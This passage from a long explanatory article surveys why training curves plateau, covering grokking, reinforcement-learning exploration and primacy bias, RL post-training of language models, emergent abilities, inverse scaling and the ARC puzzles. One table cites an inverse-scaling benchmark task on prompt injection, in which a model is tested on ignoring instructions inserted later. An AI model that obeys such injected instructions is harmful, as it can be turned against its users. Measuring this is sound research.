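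Higher learning rates, which add noise, lengthened the wait from 2,100 steps at a rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002. This counts against a third explanation, that the network is stuck in a dip and needs noise to get out. Saxe and colleagues' noise-free equation predicts a shorter wait at higher rates. Sahasrabudhe's measurements of the loss surface show a saddle, with a way down that is hundreds of times shallower than the steepest direction. He suggests that noise keeps pushing the weights back before they can follow it, but he has not tested this directly.

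Six is a slightly generous count. He says the test with deliberately wrong labels also made the task harder, so it cannot isolate the effect of noise. Most of the results come from a single run per setting, and where he did three runs, the waiting times varied a good deal.

Plateaus are also common when researchers train small models for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to work out which property of coloured shapes the number labels on pictures referred to, in *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*. The more ways there were to assign numbers to colours or shapes, the longer the plateau lasted. In the hardest versions, the network became worse at recognising the properties of a picture than it was before training. Three methods of improving that skill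 all shortened the plateau.

*Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) reports that transformers leave the plateau sooner when they train on several tasks at once. In one task, the model had to multiply two of ten values, each +1 or −1, and work out which two from the examples in the prompt. A transformer trained on this task alone was still stuck after a million steps. When it trained on this task alongside five others, it left the plateau after about 2,300 steps, although each task made up only a sixth of every batch. For linear regression, in which the model has to infer a straight-line rule from the examples, the time to leave the plateau fell from 35,600 steps to 1,900.

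During the plateau, the models gave the best answer possible without using the examples in the prompt. Kim and colleagues think the tasks share a structure that models learn faster from a mixture of tasks. They call this a tendency rather than a law because one task, which used sequences from a randomly generated automaton, did not benefit from the mixture, though it helped the other tasks.

### How common stalls are in large training runs

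Researchers mostly find long stalls in small models trained on artificial tasks, and even there only under certain conditions. Power and colleagues saw marked grokking with every operation that the network could learn, but only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could learn the operation. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss vanished with enough data. Language model pretraining usually makes about one pass through a huge, varied body of text, so it lacks the repetition that grokking needs. Kim and colleagues suggest that the variety itself makes training smoother.

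Large models show some of the same symptoms early in training. Gopalani and Hu examined copies of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo-2, that the developers had saved during training and published. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal representations rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, it fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Because this phase ends within hundreds of steps, it is unlikely to mislead anyone about a model's limits.

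Later in training, stalls seem to affect particular skills rather than the whole model. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten copies of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during its pretraining. The loss settled at different times for different groups of text, and scores on related test questions improved some time afterwards. The delay was longer for material the model learned late. This differs from the pattern with the arithmetic tables, in which a network first memorises nearly everything and later gets nearly all the new cases right at once.

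Li and colleagues' clearest plots overstate how sudden these improvements are. They grouped the test questions by the step from which the model answered them correctly for good, so a jump at that step is largely a product of the grouping. The grouping does not affect the delay in the overall scores, though ten copies give only a coarse picture of that delay. Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, found a similar delay with grammar. They compared sentences whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the training text with sentences whose key phrase had not. For all five grammatical patterns they tested, the model handled the second kind later.

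Pretraining loss is averaged over a wide range of text, so it can hide stalls in separate skills, as group averages can hide the plateaus of individual learners. A model can stall in one skill, such as arithmetic, while its overall loss keeps falling, and a flat score on an arithmetic test is weak evidence that more training would not help. Unless the learning rate is the cause, the overall loss goes flat only if most of the skills in the average stall at the same time. None of these studies found such a simultaneous stall in a large model after the first few hundred steps.

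## Reinforcement learning, from Atari to language models

The networks in the last section learned from examples that people had chosen, so a network that was doing badly still received good data. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent acts, receives a score, and adjusts its weights to make the actions that scored well more likely. Its training data come from its own actions, so a weak agent mostly sees the results of weak play. If nothing it does ever earns a reward, it can train indefinitely and learn nothing. Board-game programs that play against themselves avoid the worst of this, because one of two equally weak players still wins.

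### A game with no points to find

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, an agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen image and the score. It beat a professional games tester at many of them, but its average score was zero at Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders, get past a rolling skull and fetch a key before earning any points. DQN explored by pressing a random button now and then, and random presses almost never complete such a sequence. The learning curve stayed at zero because the agent had no successes to learn from, and a larger network would not have fixed that.

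Later agents earned a bonus for reaching screens they had seldom seen. In 2016 an agent with such a bonus reached 15 rooms of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, while the same agent without it reached two. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. It trained a family of policies (rules for choosing actions) that ranged from highly exploratory to purely score-seeking, and learned which to use at each stage of training. It also needed nearly 80 billion frames of play to pass the baseline on every game, about 400 times as many as DQN had for each game, so better exploration does not account for the whole difference.

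The zero was therefore a ceiling for agents that explored at random, at least for any practical length of training. The human baseline comes from a tester who had practised each game for about two hours, so it is not a ceiling.

### Skills that compete

An agent can also plateau when every skill it needs earns reward from the start. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a tiny problem. The agent faces one of two situations and picks one of two actions, earning 1 if the action matches the situation and 0 otherwise. Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the probabilities that it chooses correctly in the first and second situations. The two situations share one of the agent's weights, which pushes it towards the same action in both.

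If *J* is the probability of a correct answer, an agent that learns from its own attempts makes updates proportional to *J*(1 − *J*), while a classifier that sees the correct answers makes updates proportional to 1 − *J*. At *J* = 1%, the agent's update is a hundredth the size of the classifier's, because the agent earns a reward only once in a hundred tries.

The shared weight adds a second difficulty. With very small steps, *J*₁ changes at the rate

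2*J*₁²(1 − *J*₁)² − *J*₁(1 − *J*₁)*J*₂(1 − *J*₂)

and *J*₂ follows the same formula with the subscripts swapped. Suppose that *J*₁ is 0.1 and *J*₂ is 0.3. Then *J*₂ rises at a rate of 0.069 while *J*₁ falls at 0.003, so the agent gets worse at one skill while it learns the other. Once it has mastered the second skill, the competition stops, but the first has to start from very little. If *J*₁ is then 0.02, it grows more than a hundred times more slowly than *J*₂ would have grown alone at 0.3. The average score stays near 50% for a long time and then rises again.

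About 20% of simulated runs that started from low scores passed through an extremely flat plateau. The plateaus vanished when each skill had its own network, when the agent gathered data by acting at random, or when it learned from correct answers instead of rewards. With eight skills, runs went through several plateaus in a row, each exponentially longer than the last. Like Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, these agents slow down near saddle points, but here the saddles come from the agent's control over its own data. Schaul and colleagues expect the same effect in large agents that share one network across many skills, though their exact results are for small problems.

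### Agents that learn too much from their first attempts

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that poor data cannot be the only cause of stalls in RL. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly. With nine updates for every step the robot took, the agent performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with fresh weights, which learned quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

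Nikishin and colleagues call this the primacy bias, a tendency to overfit early experience, which damages later learning. In an extreme test, they let an agent collect 100 data points, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

Their remedy was to reset the last few layers of the network, or sometimes the whole network, to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance dropped after each reset and usually recovered within a few thousand steps. On some tasks, such as making a simulated humanoid run, it then exceeded its earlier level.

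| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games (1 is the human score) | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robot control (maximum 1,000) | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images (maximum 1,000) | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages that exclude the best and worst quarters of the runs. The margins of error for SAC overlap, but those for the other two do not. Resets did not help on a task that the ordinary agent already learned reliably, and also emptying the replay buffer seriously hurt performance. So a plateau of this kind is a limit of one particular set of weights, and the same architecture can pass it with different weights and the same data.

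### Larger networks

Resets also helped change opinions about network size. While image and language models grew to billions of weights, most agents for simulated robots kept networks of two to five layers, because larger ones usually did no better and sometimes did worse.

BRO, published in 2024, used a much larger critic (the network that estimates how much reward an agent can expect), with about five million weights. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, kept the critic stable, along with weight decay and periodic resets of all the weights. BRO beat the leading methods across 40 robot-control tasks. It was also the first algorithm without a learned model of its surroundings to behave almost optimally on a set of difficult tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids.

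SimBa, from the same year, changed only the network. It normalises the agent's observations and puts a shortcut around each block of layers, as He and colleagues did for image classifiers. With this network, SAC matched or beat the best methods on several sets of tasks.

In 2025 Kevin Wang and colleagues trained networks of up to 1,024 layers for agents that learn to reach goals without a hand-designed reward. Deeper networks performed 2 to 50 times better, depending on the task. The largest gains must come from tasks where shallow networks hardly ever succeeded, so they overstate the benefit for an agent that already works fairly well.

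The earlier researchers correctly found that, with their training methods, larger networks did not help. As with He and colleagues' very deep image classifiers, the limit came from training, and developers raised it mainly by changing the architecture and regularisation.

### Whether RL takes a language model beyond its base

Many developers now train language models with RL after pretraining. The usual method uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code with automatic tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, earning 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model trained this way gains no abilities beyond those of its base model (the model before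 RL).

Their main measure was pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If the chance of solving a problem on one attempt is *p*, the chance of solving it within *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92% chance of solving it within 256 tries. If RL raises the success rate per try from 1% to 50%, pass@1 gains 49 points on that problem and pass@256 gains 8. If RL lowers the rate on another problem from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 hardly changes, but the chance of success within 256 tries falls from 92% to 23%.

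Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
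| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL made the model far more reliable but did not add to the problems it could solve in 256 tries. In similar comparisons with other models, on mathematics, code and questions about images, the base model overtook its RL-trained version as the number of tries, *k*, grew. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the base model solved 23 at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

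A model given hundreds of attempts at a problem can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it solved, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25.

The evidence that RL failed to extend the model's range is stronger than the evidence that RL narrowed it. After 150 steps with each of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. Pass@256 clearly declined only later, when the model had seen each training problem nearly 30 times and its pass@1 on new problems had almost stopped rising. Some of the narrowing may come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems.

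Yue and colleagues also showed that the limit did not come from the network. Another model of the same size, trained to imitate the written reasoning of the stronger DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at every value of *k*. They claimed a ceiling only for the RL recipes of early 2025 and left open whether more RL could pass it.

### Problems that give no signal

A common training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others that the model wrote for the same problem. If answer *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

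*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem has no effect on the rewarded part of the update, which is Montezuma's Revenge again on a smaller scale. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will fail all of 16 attempts more than 98% of the time.

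Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to supply the missing signal. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem and picked 20 near the edge of its ability, ten it rarely solved and ten it had just failed to solve. They briefly trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these 20, ran ordinary GRPO, and repeated the whole cycle three times.

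Across five models, the average pass@256 on three mathematics tests ended 9.8 points above the base models, while plain RL left it 0.5 points below. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the models now solved 226. They also failed on 38 that the base models had solved, so the total unsolved fell only to 350. The three tests count equally in the average, but two have only 30 problems each, while the third has 500. One problem on a small test moves a model's score on that test by 3.3 points.

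The gain shows that the models had room to improve, but RL alone might not have produced it, because a teacher supplied the first correct solutions. The plain RL run on Qwen3-8B in the same experiment is a better counterexample to the claim that RL never extends a model's range. Its pass@256 on AIME problems rose from 23.3% to 36.7% for 2024 and from 12.2% to 36.7% for 2025.

### Longer training

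One reply to Yue and colleagues was that their runs were too short. ProRL, which NVIDIA researchers published a month later, trained a small model of 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of reasoning tasks. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, say the training took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours and produced solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. ProRL also used measures to keep the model from drifting too far or losing variety in its answers, so its gains can't be attributed to length alone.

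Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in runs of the same length. They trained Qwen and Gemma models on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. Most often, pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, as Yue and colleagues had reported. On BoxNet, a planning task that the Qwen base model rarely solved, RL raised pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0% and pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9%. On a set of programming contest problems, pass@1024 moved in one direction after training on mathematics alone and in the other when they added 5,000 coding problems to the training data.

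They then compared the methods the Qwen model used on 240 questions before and after RL, with 16 answers per question from each version. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the answers after RL used binary search, which is faster.

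That does not prove the base model would never have used binary search there, since a method it chooses once in a hundred answers would be missing from a sample of 16 about 85% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL can broaden the set of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts just by making rare methods more common. ProRL's wider coverage is therefore compatible with Yue and colleagues' view that RL only redistributes probability among methods the base model already has. No finite number of attempts can show that a base model could never produce a solution. For practical purposes, though, a model lacks a solution that it finds once in a million tries, and by that standard RL can extend a model's abilities but often doesn't.

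### An S-curve for RL runs

Khatri and colleagues studied ordinary reliability, the pass rate on a single attempt, and asked where it levels off as compute grows. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours in all, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that learned mathematics. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems, and they fitted the curve

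*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R*(*C*) is the pass rate after *C* GPU-hours, and *R*₀ is the starting rate. *A* is the pass rate that the run approaches with unlimited compute, which is a ceiling only for that recipe. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain, and *B* determines how steep the curve is.

In their longest run, they fitted the curve to data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and then trained to 100,000. The later measurements closely followed the forecast, with *A* at 0.645. This is good evidence that stable runs behave predictably, but the test was easier than a doubling of GPU-hours suggests, because the curve had already visibly bent. With the fitted values of *C*ₘ = 10,909 and *B* = 1.70, the model had made 93% of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% at 100,000.

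The estimated ceiling also depended on the formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling, the usual form for pretraining, to the same run. Using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem solved. When the fit started at 5,000 GPU-hours instead, the estimate fell to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 both times. Their search capped the S-curve's ceiling at 0.8, but the best fit was well below that, so the cap probably made no difference. It may be impossible to estimate a curve's ceiling from data collected before it bends.

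Cheng and colleagues trained the same base model in two runs that differed only in their data, one using mathematics alone and the other mathematics and code. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to the first 200 steps of each run, and both fitted almost perfectly. When they extended the runs to 350 steps, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while the model trained on both flattened as the S-curve predicted.

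### Which changes raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues first changed one part of a basic recipe at a time, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours, and several changes raised the fitted ceiling, *A*. The largest effect they describe came from numerical precision. The processors that wrote the answers and those that updated the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same text, and using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61. Using a different loss function and removing problems the model had already mastered also raised it.

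They combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, and then reverted one choice at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings all fell within the 0.02 margin of error, and the changes mainly affected speed. For example, *B* was 2.01 with the newer loss function and 1.77 with an older one. The precise arithmetic no longer mattered much for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. A repair can raise the ceiling of a fragile recipe and add little to a robust one, so whether a choice "sets the ceiling" depends on the rest of the recipe.

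Other changes raised the ceiling even from ScaleRL, but two of them slowed the early part of the run.

| Recipe | Compute to reach half the gain (GPU-hours) | Fitted ceiling *A* |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

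According to the fitted curves, the standard recipe had made 58% of its gain after 3,000 GPU-hours, while the version with longer answers had made only 8%. Someone who compared them at that point would have dropped the longer-answer version, which had the higher ceiling. With small batches, scores on outside tests stopped improving early while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

Some popular recipes never reached a smooth plateau. One based on GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were cut off at the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that performance typically collapsed once this happened to 10% to 15% of answers. Their S-curve therefore describes stable recipes well but does not predict the ceiling of a run that is about to break down.

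### Stalled or saturated

A curve can go flat because the model always fails the remaining problems (a stalled run) or because it already solves nearly all of them (a saturated run). The distinction is useful because the remedies are opposite. GRPO loses its signal either way, since when all eight answers to a problem are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) addresses saturation by starting the model from the opening of one of its failed attempts, so that the outcome becomes uncertain again.

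The average reward is enough to distinguish a run that always solves every problem from one that never solves any, but most real runs contain a mixture. If a run always solves half its problems and never solves the other half, its average reward stays at 0.5 and it has nothing to learn from. Counting the problems where every answer is right, and separately those where every answer is wrong, would reveal this.

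Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives similar advice based on runs on one or a few processors. If the reward is zero, Verma first checks whether the answers to a problem ever earn different rewards and whether the program that reads the answers works. If the reward is above zero but the solve rate stays flat, Verma first asks whether the model can solve the task at all. A rising training curve can also mislead. Verma describes a run in which reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

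A flat total can also hide changes in opposite directions. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained a model to carry out tasks on a computer by typing commands. The model learned by imitating a stronger model's recorded sessions instead of by RL, and they varied how much of each session it saw. With the first 12,000 tokens of each session, it succeeded 111 times, with eight tries per task. Raising the limit to 16,000 tokens made training take 43% longer, and the model succeeded 110 times.

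The extra data made no difference on that measure. But the number of tasks the model solved at least once fell from 29 to 26, while the average number of successes on each solved task rose from 3.83 to 4.23 out of eight. The number of tasks it solved only once or twice fell from 12 to 9. The model had become more consistent on a narrower set of tasks, much as RL had made Yue and colleagues' models more reliable without extending the range of problems they could solve.

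Dang and colleagues then trained a model on short openings of the sessions. They continued training it on only those longer sessions to whose later parts this model already assigned fairly high probability. With the same limit of 16,000 tokens, successes rose from 110 to 126, and the number of tasks the model solved at least six times out of eight rose from 9 to 14. The longer sessions contained something useful, and the plateau at 111 came from training on all of them.

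## Tasks on which larger models showed no gain

The RL curves followed a single model through its training. Developers of language models also compare finished models of different sizes, with one point per model. On some tasks, scores stay at zero or at the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which a still larger model could do the task. Someone who had tested only the smaller models might have concluded that size did not help. Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it.

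"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, a four-option exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

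Another test, Word in Context, asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored at chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might impose a ceiling, and proposed a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, which kept GPT-3's basic design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

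Such plateaus can end without an increase in model size. On 14 tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, but PaLM with 62 billion performed above chance, despite being trained with less compute. Better training data may explain this, though nobody has isolated the cause.

### Answers that count only if every token is right

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring often creates the flat part of the curve. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*¹⁰.

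| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers with all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 59.9% |

The model in the second row gets three fewer tokens wrong per answer than the model in the first, and it scores 11 points higher. The model in the third row gets only 1.5 fewer wrong than the second, but it scores 49 points higher. On a test of 200 questions, the first model has an 82% chance of scoring zero, although it gets half of the tokens right.

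Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored answers all or nothing, accuracy stayed flat as model size increased, then jumped. When they rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on the all-or-nothing score.

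"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities previously reported there appeared under either exact match or multiple choice with credit only if the model's top option is correct. Both are common ways to score a test, so that figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper's arithmetic experiments are more convincing because only the scoring changed, and the new scores showed that the models had been improving during the plateau.

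The same multiplication applies to steps of reasoning. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) plots the scores of 19 models on a Korean reasoning test. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ operations scored near zero, and scores rose suddenly above that level. The proposed explanation is that errors accumulate from step to step.

This account has limits. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers improved while their scores stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise. Partial credit can also be a poor guide to success. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task, token edit distance correlated only weakly with exact match and had its own plateau at larger model sizes.

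Results on multiple-choice questions are harder to explain this way, because each answer is a single choice and errors can't multiply. On these questions, Schaeffer and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with the Brier score, and LaMDA's jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that gives 100% to one chosen at random averages 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. The score can therefore halve without the model learning anything about the answers.

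Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, avoided this problem by also measuring the probability that a model gave to the correct option. They trained more than 30 models with up to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks. Performance on eight tasks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in two languages), models stayed at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option, so some flat starts are probably real. However, they found the threshold only in models they trained themselves, and their check on Meta's LLaMA models covered only question answering and commonsense reasoning, which had no such threshold.

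### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Performance that falls as models grow seems to be stronger evidence against scale than a flat curve. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which this happens. The organisers tested the 99 submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. Eleven won third prizes and none won a higher prize, partly because many of the tasks did not demonstrate serious real-world consequences.

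McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes. In some tasks, what a model remembers from training overrides its instructions. In one, the model imitates faulty human reasoning. Other tasks contain an easier task that resembles the real one, or give examples that are correct but misleading. They conclude that scale alone may not bring progress on some tasks.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, had already run the winning tasks on PaLM, whose largest version used about five times the compute of any model in the original contest. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent, except for Prompt Injection, where it gives the loss, so lower is better.

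| Task and what the model has to do | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion | Wei and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction: repeat a sentence, mistakes included | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap: give a famous quotation a new ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens: infer "not P" from "if P then Q" and "not Q" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
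| Negation QA: answer questions with "not" added | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs: round to significant figures, not decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect: judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra: solve an equation after misleading examples | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Rising |
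| Redefine: use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown: pick the fact that would help answer a question | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression: break a repeating pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Prompt Injection: ignore instructions inserted later (loss) | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 | Inverse |

Six curves turned upward, one rose throughout, and four did not. These counts overstate the recovery in one respect, because only two of the six U-shaped tasks, Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, ended above the smallest model's score. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar objection about three of the others. But among the four "inverse" tasks, only performance on Redefine fell at every step. Two were nearly level between the two largest models, and the loss on Prompt Injection had started to improve.

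Wei and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain a distractor. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt has ten examples in which good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose. A small model guesses. A medium-sized model learns to judge bets by whether they won, which gives the wrong answer to the test questions and would explain how its score can fall to 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A large model works out the odds. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it experimentally.

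With one solved example in the prompt, the curves for all four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat. When the example also included the reasoning, the largest PaLM's score on Into the Unknown rose to 83.4%. OpenAI's GPT-4 later did better than earlier models on Into the Unknown, had mixed results on Pattern Match Suppression and did poorly on Memo Trap.

Nobody seems to have published results for the eleven tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether larger models ever began to do better on Redefine. Researchers still report inverse scaling on other tasks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark, on which larger Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models do worse than smaller ones. The paper calls the gap very large, but it measured the gap on problems selected because larger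 models did worse on them, which exaggerates it. It also reports that limiting answer length reverses the ranking. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning, not a larger model, lowers accuracy.

### The ARC puzzles

The best-known test on which scale seemed not to help is François Chollet's ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in early 2024. According to The Decoder, many people took these scores as a sign that scaling up language models had limits. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, introduced the next version, ARC-AGI-2, with the slogan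 "Scale is not enough".

Scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose sharply in late 2024. OpenAI's o1, trained with RL to write out long reasoning before answering, reached 32%. The programmer Jeremy Berman got 53% by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write candidate programs and improving them over many generations. In December, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored over 75%. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called this a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said that more compute could not have brought earlier models to that score.

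People disagreed about what had produced the result. Chollet suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while it worked on a puzzle. The researcher Nathan Lambert thought o3 could be a single language model trained with more reinforcement learning. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich called the result a very impressive leap but, according to *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked. OpenAI had trained the tested version on most of the public example puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format.

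Either way, the method had changed. Models that answer without such reasoning were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so the claim that pretraining alone would not solve it has held up. The broader claim, that language models could not solve it, was wrong. A model need not be large to get a fair score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

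The best competition entry scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2025 (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) and 91.25% in 2026. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's list of results.

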